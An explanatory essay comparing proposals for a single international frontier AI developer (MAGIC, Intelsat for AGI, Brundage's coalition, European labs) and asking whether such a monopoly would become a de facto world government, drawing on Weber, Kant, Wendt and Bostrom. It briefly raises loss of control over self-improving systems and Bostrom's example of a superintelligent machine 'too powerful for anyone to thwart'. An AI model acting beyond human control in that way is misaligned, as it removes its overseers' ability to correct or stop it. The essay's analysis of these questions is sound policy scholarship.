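# A single international monopoly on frontier AI development as a de facto world government

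## Why some people want one international developer of frontier AI

Some researchers and technologists have proposed, mostly for safety reasons, that governments build the most powerful AI together in one multinational organisation and forbid everyone else to build it. But these proposals also raise the question of whether that organisation would end up ruling the states that founded it, and everyone else.

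*AGI and World Government*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, suggests that the first company, country or coalition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a de facto world government. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people do. A de facto world government is a body that can make its decisions prevail over all states on the most important matters, whatever its legal title. Bottlenecks might slow progress after AGI, and competitors might soon catch up. But if AI then improves itself fast enough, the first project to reach AGI could turn into such a government "organically", without anyone having planned it.

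### The basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so each new generation of models replaces the last at the frontier. Developers train a model by using specialised chips to process enormous amounts of text and other data, gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model performs well. These numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model.

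Training a frontier model is very expensive, while copying its weights costs almost nothing. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), Hassabis said that after an open release "the whole world can use it for anything". Anyone who stole the weights could do much the same. A body with the only legal right to develop frontier AI would therefore have to guard its weights as closely as its data centres.

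Any such legal right needs a boundary, and the usual candidate is a compute threshold: a limit on the computation that goes into training a model, above which special rules apply. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single sum or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for standard models is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 10¹² weights and 2 × 10¹³ tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already draws a line of this kind at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer. Under a monopoly, crossing the line without permission would be illegal.

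Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis prefers to measure ability directly, counting a model as "Frontier-class" if it reaches certain scores on a regularly updated set of tests. This is closer to what people worry about, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a ban. A model can be tested only after it has been trained, whereas an inspector can in principle check a compute limit before training begins.

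People also disagree about what AGI means. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* defines it as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Hassabis's definition requires all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and he told Perrigo that his test is whether an AI could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. A system could take over most paid work and still fail that test. The economic definition is more useful for working out who rules, because tax revenue, arms production and workers' bargaining power all depend on who or what does the work. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, is further off on either definition.

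Hassabis described two main worries to Perrigo. The first is that people will lose control of self-improving systems. This is a problem of alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. The second is that individuals or "rogue nations" will use the technology for harmful ends. Alignment does not solve this problem, because a system that faithfully follows orders does not protect anyone from the person giving them. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the model specification, the written statement of how an AI system should behave and whose instructions it should follow. At present each company writes its own (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls its version a constitution), but a sole developer would write the only one in force at the frontier.

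The last basic idea is the intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes very rapid because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, a January 2026 newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, describes an early form of this feedback loop, in which AI coding tools help laboratories make better AI, including better coding tools, which then help with the next round. Wright distinguishes this from full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design their own successors with little human involvement.

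The loop matters for politics because it could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every twelve months, and that a rival follows the leader's path six months behind. The leader is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. Now suppose that the leader's doubling time drops to one month. Six months later, the leader's capability has doubled six times, while the rival, still six months behind, has only reached the point where the leader's speed-up began. The leader is now 64 times as capable. This is why people who expect an intelligence explosion care so much about leads that look small. Real capability has no single scale like this, however, and shortages of chips, electricity or experimental results might keep the doubling time from falling nearly so far.

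### The race in 2026

A few private companies now lead frontier AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, offer the strongest public models. Hassabis describes the field as in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which advances outpace understanding. Nonzero reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled to $20 billion in 2025, while Anthropic's grew tenfold, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

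In January 2026 Hassabis judged the leading Chinese AI companies to be "maybe only six months behind", with ByteDance the most capable, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of his Bloomberg interview. He said they had yet to show they could innovate beyond the frontier. He also thought that the Chinese company DeepSeek had exaggerated how little computation it needed, since it had relied in part on the outputs of Western models. If he is right, some of the Chinese companies' speed depends on having more advanced developers to learn from.

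AI has begun to speed up AI research. In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully was still a few years away. By January 2026 people using the new coding tools inside the big laboratories were reporting that the tools had begun to speed up progress. Wright suggests in Nonzero that this may help explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a clearly better flagship model within a few months. These reports are impressions rather than measurements, and they come from companies that sell the tools. But Hassabis's July 2026 essay already lists the control of "increasingly agentic, recursively self-improving systems" among the problems on the horizon.

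The winner of such a race might stay ahead for good. In a 2023 investor presentation quoted by Nonzero, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. Hassabis estimated that Chinese developers were still within months of the frontier in January 2026. But the prediction was about later generations of models, and a faster feedback loop would test it more severely than anything has so far.

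None of these companies has much reason to slow down alone, because a less cautious one would take its place. Countries face the same problem, and the proposals for a single developer start from it. Amodei and Hassabis shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, and by Wright's account both thought that a slower race would be better for the world but that geopolitics ruled it out.

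### From a physics laboratory to a sole developer

The oldest version of the idea is named after CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Governments founded it in 1954 to rebuild European science after the war and to pay for machines that no single country could afford. More than twenty member states now fund it. According to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, each member state has one vote on the council, which decides by simple majority. Over 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's largest accelerator.

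Calls for a "CERN for AI" go back to at least 2017, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one in the *New York Times*. The computer scientist Holger Hoos later spoke of a "beacon" that would attract talent from around the world. Most of these early calls were for a public research centre that would work alongside the companies. Chatham House discusses an institute for safety research that would be far from a world government. The institute would probably not control the most capable systems, and Chatham House lists its dependence on the companies for information about their own models as one of its hurdles.

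In 2023 the idea took a stricter form. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued for moving the riskiest research into a controlled, centralised environment free of the profit motive. That October, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a consortium of states that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. CERN has never had such a monopoly. A physicist who dislikes its priorities can work at another laboratory, and a government can build its own accelerator, but the MAGIC proposal would forbid the equivalent in advanced AI. People use the name "CERN for AI" for both kinds of body, so it is hard to know which one a given supporter wants.

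Interest revived in 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) largely assumed that a central project would exist and discussed how to organise it. Its recommendations include a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and a "geopolitics division" that would do some of the work of a foreign ministry by following adversaries' progress and preparing for threats of military action.

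Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026) observes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. The series' own preferred model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In one part of the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that most of the gains would come from a project that has a legal or de facto monopoly on AGI development and also makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Most of the series is work in progress, from a line of research that its authors do not currently plan to pursue. The literature on this question is still small, and much of it is provisional.

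The best-known recent endorsement came from Hassabis. On 20 January 2026, at Bloomberg House in Davos, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked him whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he replied (quoted in Nonzero), and described his long-standing dream of "an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the best minds in the world, including philosophers, social scientists and economists, would work together on the final steps to AGI. But he said a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment".

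Hassabis's quoted answer only partly supports a monopoly, though supporters of one sometimes cite it as an endorsement. In it, he spoke of collaboration but did not mention a ban on anyone who stayed outside. Chang's question had also removed the main difficulty by supposing that all the competitors were willing.

His later plan is more modest. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests could later become a condition of entry to the American market. Hassabis hopes that other countries would then help build shared standards, but the plan does not include a joint laboratory, and companies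 would still compete to develop AI. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that he gave up the post of chief executive in August, and Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) describes him as using the change to press for independent oversight.

People keep finding new uses for the CERN label. In September, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) used it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* for a different idea, an institutional response by scientists to AI's growing role in their own work.

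### What a monopoly promises

Some people want a single developer of frontier AI because, with no competitors, it would not have to cut corners on safety for fear of coming second. If a model behaved in ways its makers did not understand, the developer could stop for as long as it took to find out why, without being overtaken. Researchers who now work for rival companies and keep their methods secret could work together on the same problems.

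The first two of these benefits depend on the ban, since a rival outside the project would restart the race. Expertise could be pooled without a ban, and an ordinary research centre modelled on CERN could do some of this. MacAskill's second condition requires a check on the country that leads the project. The project must be strong enough to stop anyone else from developing frontier AI, but its most powerful member must be unable to use it to rule.

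## What the proposals would create

Most of the bodies that people have called a "CERN for AI" would have no power to stop anyone else from building AI. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay that argues for a regulator instead, summarises them in a reply to a reader, which the essay's author wrote with the AI model Claude. According to the reply, the label covered a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. Only the joint project could become a monopoly, and only if something stopped everyone else from building frontier models.

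People who like the name "CERN for AI" also disagree about which projects deserve it. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, has used it since 2018 for publicly owned and operated research infrastructure, according to its page *CERN for AI*. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, the network, now called Cairne, complains that none of the Commission's initiatives follows the CERN model. Its criteria include a founding treaty, purely public funding, independence from industry and from any single nation, and a governing council with one scientific and one political delegate per member. A laboratory could meet all of these criteria while its rivals continued to operate freely.

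### Laboratory, regulator and sole developer

It helps to ask whether a proposed body would build frontier AI itself, and whether anyone else would still be allowed to.

A shared laboratory adds one more builder or research centre to the existing ones. The safety institute that Chatham House discusses would need its own data centres and high-performance computers, and staff to manage relations with the commercial laboratories, which would continue their work.

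A regulator would oversee AI development without building AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections, while countries enforce the rules through their own laws. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a similar agency for AI, which would handle monitoring and verification. Only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Such an agency might have a great deal of influence over developers, but it would not own any frontier models.

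A sole developer would build frontier AI, and the law would forbid anyone else to do so. It is the only one of the proposed bodies that is a monopoly by design.

A ban on dangerous AI advances could also apply to everyone, with no exempt developer, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. The paper acknowledges that its agreement would forgo useful capabilities and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though it considers that risk smaller than under the present course. Enforcing any such ban takes power over states and companies, but this one would not leave a sole developer with technology forbidden to everyone else.

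Some proposals include several of these bodies but keep them legally separate. The Future of Life Institute's page proposes its agency alongside a "CERN for AI", which would centralise frontier training in one facility and share the resulting models under the agency's supervision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates four institutions: national regulators, an international agency to monitor them, an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a joint developer. A government could therefore support the other three without joining the joint developer.

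### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the clearest design for a sole developer. They object to testing models only after training, because a system may acquire dangerous abilities during training. They argue that someone must therefore monitor the run and be able to stop it, and conclude that development must happen in one central facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

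The need for close oversight justifies a monopoly only with a further premise, for instance that rivals under competitive pressure will hide problems or outpace inspectors. Belfield's regulators would also have independent evaluators examine systems throughout training, but inside several competing companies.

Under the plan, each signatory state would require the cloud-computing companies in its territory to block any training run above a set size, and the states would verify one another's enforcement. The suggested limit, given in a footnote, is 10²⁴ FLOP. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that limit after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the suggested limit was a twentieth of the compute OpenAI had used for a model already on sale. Another footnote describes a less strict version with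 two limits. Developers above a "Frontier Threshold" would have to report their runs and accept audits, and runs would be prohibited by default only above a higher "Horizon Threshold".

According to the paper, signatories would need no new monitoring at home, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. This tracking works best as a check when the developer rents its computers from another company. Google develops frontier models and runs its own cloud, so it would be reporting on itself.

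For the longer term, the proposal adds controls on hardware. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their blueprints and the equipment for making them to states that had not signed and to signatories that broke the rules. The proposal cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. It predicts that the number will grow as chips improve and become cheaper. More efficient algorithms would also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so MAGIC would lower the limit over time, and the ban would cover smaller training runs.

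Inside the facility, researchers would begin with systems of about GPT-4's ability and try to find designs they could prove safe. If they failed, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would move on to general-purpose systems only later. The authors think these could automate a large fraction of the economic tasks people now do, so if MAGIC succeeded, it would own the most valuable technology in the world economy.

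Security would be close to that of a nuclear weapons programme. Sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet, scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would stop staff from doing similar work after they left. One suggested possible site is Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The paper concedes that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed institution. As a compromise, it proposes a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure.

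Any state could join, and all signatories would share the benefits. But to protect the research, the MAGIC proposal would accept broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the most advanced work. A state could thus give up its right to build frontier AI without seeing what MAGIC was building. The proposal treats the economic benefits and greater safety as reason enough to sign. Ordinary specialised systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal everywhere.

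The paper leaves the politics aside. In its scenario, the United States and a few other countries would first impose national moratoria, which could then become the basis of a treaty.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later version of the proposal, would have MAGIC enforce the compute limit as well as benefit from it, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states. The paper is dated September 2025 but keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps because most of it addresses the British AI Safety Summit of 2023. Only MAGIC could develop AI above a "moratorium threshold". Between that and a lower "danger threshold", other developers would need supervision by MAGIC or a regulator it had certified, and would have to show in advance that their systems were safe. MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system with which world leaders could halt training or withdraw models already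 in use.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill's design, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more concrete than MAGIC and much more favourable to the companies. It includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics and hopes they will make the idea easier to criticise.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips, to make China more likely to join later. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Other governments could buy in later, as could companies with a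 market value above $1 trillion. He concedes that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything.

The organisation would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence, rather than employ a large staff of scientists in a sealed facility. It would own the resulting models. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, with safeguards against a takeover by the host.

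MacAskill's project would also try to speed up AI development at first. He wants training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that the project is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He estimates that on current trends the largest run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Governments could help by ordering chips years ahead, commissioning power plants and waiving environmental restrictions. He accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, and says he would gladly make that trade for more control over when to stop and start. MAGIC's researchers, by contrast, would not scale up until they had a proof of safety.

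The draft treaty is less strict than MacAskill's summary, in which members would "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". Under the draft, a member could train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if it had the organisation's approval and accepted oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. The restriction therefore targets the intelligence explosion, and a very large model for some other purpose might get permission. The organisation would still decide which of its potential competitors could proceed.

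The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and would leave far more work legal in 2026, but it might soon become restrictive. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the limit, could be possible by 2030. The draft lets the organisation change the limit as algorithms improve and people learn more about what models can do.

Members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, and only they could buy frontier chips. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other founders 15 percent between them, and later investors up to 23 percent. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. The last 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. A country that trained large models without permission would lose its good standing and, with it, all AI-related trade. MacAskill would accept a de facto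 monopoly as well as a legal one, if it lasted at least a short time.

### Pooling projects without a ban

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes a de facto monopoly in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A coalition of companies and countries would start small, grow steadily, and eventually become the leading developer of advanced AI for civilian use. He notes that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves much open, including which countries would take part and whether the project would consolidate AI development or complement it, and he was unsure whether to keep using it.

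His coalition would begin with security, so that thieves could not easily steal what it built later. Members would jointly design tamper-resistant chips and very large, very secure data centres, which he says do not yet exist. At this stage companies could share a site, its power supply and its guards while keeping their chips separate. They would then work together on safety, test one another's models, and agree on milestones and acceptable levels of risk for further scaling. They would combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets only after that, to push AI well beyond human ability. Finally, they would distribute the results by offering remote access to the best systems and releasing weaker versions more freely.

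Brundage expects the steps to overlap, but their order still matters because companies could learn to trust one another on security and testing before they gave up the secrets that keep them in business. He leaves how they would make money from the pooled technology as "an exercise to the reader", but laboratories that depend on investors are unlikely to merge their best work without an answer.

He proposes no law against outside projects. He relies instead on the coalition's lead, which, if large enough, would prevent a small project from catching up even if it ignored safety altogether. He worries about "rogue projects", and suggests that the coalition might divide its algorithmic secrets among separate teams so that a single defector could not take everything. He also says he does not imagine the coalition entirely replacing private companies, and he would spread decisions about the technology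 more widely than the technology itself. But if the coalition keeps its lead, outsiders will be unable to build frontier AI, even though his proposal does not ban them from doing so.

Belfield's joint developer is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with an agreed pilot project, expand its investment according to the results, then "fold in remaining projects", and only at the end negotiate agreements with adversaries. The partnership would have no exclusive right to large training runs. Other developers would be subject to national regulators, which might eventually require approval before a large run. They would also be subject to the chip agreement, which would bar countries without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips. Belfield describes access to chips as a key incentive to take part in each of his four institutions.

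High costs would also help keep competitors out. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another increase of that size is possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of advanced chips, hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. He concludes that almost no company could afford it, though several can afford today's runs. He says his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or if algorithms became much more efficient.

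### A European laboratory

The European plans use the CERN label without proposing a monopoly. Two papers from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, call for the European Union to build its own frontier models. *CERN for AI* asks for €30–35 billion over three years, mostly for competitive computing power, and proposes that the laboratory pursue several approaches to trustworthy AI at once. *Building CERN for AI* bases the laboratory's research structure on that of ARPA, the American agency known for funding ambitious and risky projects.

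The laboratory's stated purpose is to compete. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* presents it as a way to catch up with the United States and China. The Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* refers to a market share worth trillions of euros, which assumes there would be other sellers.

It is uncertain whether the laboratory could keep up. Its budget is perhaps a tenth of what Belfield expects the largest projects to need by 2030, and *A CERN for AI is a distraction* predicts that a new laboratory of this kind would remain two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues, 2025), however, argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable countries other than the two leaders, could feasibly produce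 frontier models and is essential for protecting its members' sovereignty. MAGIC would make either laboratory illegal once it reached the frontier, and Intelsat for AGI would require any member hosting one to ask permission.

### Monopoly by law and monopoly in fact

| Design | Members | Who builds | What is forbidden outside | How others are kept out | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs the treaty | One secure international facility | Training above a set limit (10²⁴ FLOP suggested) | Cloud companies block large runs; export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | All signatory states |
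| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight other founders; later, other states and large companies | Contracted companies | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without approval | Control of chips; loss of AI-related trade | Investors in proportion to their stake; a smaller share for countries in good standing |
| Brundage's coalition | A growing group of companies and countries | Member companies, which gradually pool their work | Nothing | A lead too large to close | The whole world, through remote access and weaker models |
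| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | A public-private project | Nothing reserved to the project, though regulators may refuse approval | Cost; control of chips | Participants first, with wide sharing as the aim |
| European laboratory | European Union countries | A new European institution | Nothing | They are not | Mainly Europe's economy and public |

A ban creates a legal monopoly, but a de facto monopoly can exist without one if outsiders cannot get a resource they need. The proposals rely on two such resources, money and chips.

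Money alone probably buys a limited time. If GPT-4 marks the frontier of 2023 and a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030, the largest runs grow by a factor of about 3.7 a year, since 10,000^(1/7) ≈ 3.7. Suppose that a project follows MacAskill's advice and trains on three or ten times as much computation as anyone else. At that rate of growth, the others reach the same scale after

log 3 / log 3.7 ≈ 0.8 years, or log 10 / log 3.7 ≈ 1.8 years.

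The calculated lead is roughly ten to twenty-one months, not counting secret improvements in algorithms or the chance that an intelligence explosion would widen it.

Control of chips could last longer, because outsiders would be unable to buy them however much money they had. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A few governments acting together could therefore deny frontier AI to most of the world without passing any law about training it.

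The two kinds of monopoly also support each other. A treaty binds only the states that sign it, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues add export controls to their moratorium. A state that never joined MAGIC could train a large model without violating the treaty, but export controls would make it harder to get the chips.

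## What counts as a world government

A body can have a monopoly without governing anyone. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it needs its government's permission to export those machines. Whether a monopoly on frontier AI would amount to government depends on what AI can do and on what counts as governing. In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, the sociologist Martin Shaw (2015) thinks that the Western states, led by the United States, and the international institutions they dominate already form an "incipient" global state, though he calls the development highly contradictory. Under such a loose definition, an AI monopoly run by the United States and its allies would only be a new part of an existing world government.

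### Authority, force and supremacy

The political theorist Catherine Lu's *World Government* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes world government as the idea of all humankind "united under one common political authority". This definition doesn't specify what the authority does or how it makes people obey. The international law scholar Richard Falk, whom Lu quotes, sets four minimum requirements: third parties settle all disputes peacefully and by law, states disarm completely, a global legislature can enforce what it passes, and there is some central leadership. The philosopher John Rawls used the term to mean a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. Falk and Rawls both describe something like an ordinary state that covers the whole planet, and no existing body closely resembles that.

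The usual definition of a state comes from the sociologist Max Weber's *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), which defines a state by its distinctive means, physical force, rather than by its aims. A state is a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory, so that others may use force only as far as the state permits. Weber thought that most people obey a state because they accept its authority, not because it uses violence, and "legitimate" here means only that they accept it. A world state is a state whose territory is the whole Earth.

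By Weber's definition, a sole developer of frontier AI would not be a state as long as armies and police still answered to national governments, even if it ran half the world economy. A monopoly on the legitimate use of frontier AI would amount to Weber's monopoly on the legitimate use of force only if whoever controlled frontier AI could also defeat or disable any army.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. His definition neither requires legitimacy nor compares the singleton with a state. The agency's powers would include preventing any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. According to the EA Forum's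 entry on singletons, humanity need only behave "roughly like a coherent agent".

### Where the definitions come apart

A singleton does not have to be a state or even an organisation. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, while people hardly noticed it in daily life. Another is a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow such a code and can detect cheats, everyone else has a selfish reason to adopt it. If the code were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world's conduct, Bostrom would call the result a singleton, even though it would have no capital, no officials and nobody to appeal to.

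A world government also need not be a singleton. Suppose that all countries accepted the legal authority of a world parliament but kept their armies, and that any of the three largest armies could defeat whatever force the parliament raised. The parliament would be a common political authority in Lu's sense, but it could not prevent threats to its own supremacy. Rawls thought a world government might well end up in a similar position, as a "fragile empire" with regions fighting for their freedom.

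The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes several layers of authority instead of a choice between sovereign states and an all-powerful centre. A world government would have the final say on some matters, with the means to enforce it, and states would have the final say on others. Most supporters of a sole developer seem to want something similar, since their body would decide who may build the most capable AI and leave schools, courts and pensions to states. This division may be hard to maintain because AI could also affect the matters left to states.

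A monopoly on one technology amounts to a singleton or a world government only when its holder can use the technology to make others obey. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but it doesn't have that power. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "sole disposition of offensive weapons", which would have been a monopoly on force. The American plan that year for an international atomic authority was narrower, but it also covered a technology that could decide wars. Frontier AI is harder to classify because the same model might write software, design medicines and direct drones.

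### Kant's fear and Wendt's forecast

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against world government. In *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, a supplement to his 1795 essay on peace, he prefers a world of separate states to their merger under one superior power, even though he regards separate states as being in a condition of war. He argues that laws lose their force as the area of government grows, and fears that under a world government "a soulless despotism falls into anarchy after stifling the seeds of the good". He also uses the term "universal monarchy". Fang (2024) points out in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that eighteenth-century writers used this term for any supreme power entitled to intervene in the affairs of all European states, so it could cover a committee as well as a king.

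Scholars disagree about what Kant was rejecting, since he also thought a world republic was correct in theory. Pauline Kleingeld takes him to oppose only the creation of a world state by force, and Arthur Ripstein reads the passage as an attack on colonialism. Fang replies that Kant knew most states had begun in violence, and that a state is despotic because of how it governs now. On Fang's reading, a world state is more dangerous for two reasons. Its business would be so remote from ordinary life that citizens would lose interest in the public debate Kant relied on to restrain rulers. Its rulers would also have no foreign rivals. In a world of many states, a ruler who crushes freedom damages industry and trade and leaves the state weaker than its neighbours, so fear of war protects some liberty at home.

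The second reason creates a problem for the case for a sole developer. Supporters value the absence of rivals because it would let the developer slow down for safety, but on this reading of Kant it also removes a ruler's reason to treat people well. Bostrom has a similar worry about singletons. At present, a badly run country may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or copy a better neighbour, but none of this could happen to a bad singleton. He adds that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.

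The political scientist Alexander Wendt reaches almost the opposite conclusion in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). He adopts Weber's definition and argues that the world is moving towards a single monopoly on legitimate organised violence. He argues that people and groups will fight to be recognised as equals with rights, and that refusing them recognition becomes more dangerous as weapons become more destructive. In a draft he guessed that the monopoly would arrive within a century, though he said his argument didn't depend on the date.

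Wendt describes five stages. States at first recognise no one's rights, then accept one another's sovereignty, later give up war as a way of settling disputes, and then promise to defend one another. Even this fourth stage is unstable, because a member could leave and rearm, so the last step is an authority whose decisions bind everyone. Great powers have the least reason to take that step, but Wendt expects them to give way once smaller powers and armed groups have weapons that can seriously threaten them.

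Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against about 200 when he was writing. He concedes that this evidence is not decisive. The long-run decline is striking, but it does not show that the number will reach one, and the number has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, rejects the claim that a world state is inevitable. Shannon objects that Wendt's theory both relies on human choices and neglects them, which distracts from the question of what conditions would make a world state possible.

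In Wendt's account, a world state needs only four things: unified control of force, general acceptance, the exclusive right to enforce the law, and the ability to act as one. Its members could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics. They could even keep national armies, provided that some structure could command a joint response to threats, and nobody would need to be world president. By this standard, an AI monopoly could still count as a government without a world army or president.

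Wendt also answers Kant, arguing that a despotic world state would be unstable because the people it refused to recognise as equals would keep struggling against it. This assumes that they could struggle effectively. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and other security technologies might allow a singleton to prevent internal challenges from ever emerging, in which case it could last forever. If Bostrom is right, Wendt's argument is weakest for a government that owes its position to superior technology.

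### A four-part test

A de facto world government is a body whose decisions prevail over all states on the most important matters. Four properties help show how close a body comes to being one.

**Breadth** is how much of life the body's decisions govern. Falk and Rawls require nearly the full range of government, while Wendt requires only control of security. Indirect control also counts, so a body that could switch off a country's electricity would have influence over the country's hospitals even if the body had no formal authority over health.

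**Supremacy** is whether the body's decisions prevail over the strongest state. The evidence for it comes from cases in which the strongest state objected to a decision and was overruled. Obedience by weak countries does not show supremacy, nor does a strong country's compliance with a decision it already wanted.

**Independence** is whether the body acts apart from its members. It is more independent if it has its own revenue, staff and means of enforcement, and if its rules bar officials from taking instructions from governments.

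**Permanence** depends on whether anyone can dissolve the body or leave it. Voters in a democracy can replace their leaders but usually cannot opt out of the state, so a government can be permanent even if it holds regular elections.

Supremacy, breadth, independence and permanence are all matters of degree. A body without supremacy is not a world government, and one with supremacy but very little breadth governs only a small part of life. Independence helps show whether the body itself governs or a powerful member governs through it. Permanence affects how much is at stake, but a body that had the other three properties for only five years would still be a world government during that time.

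### Hard cases

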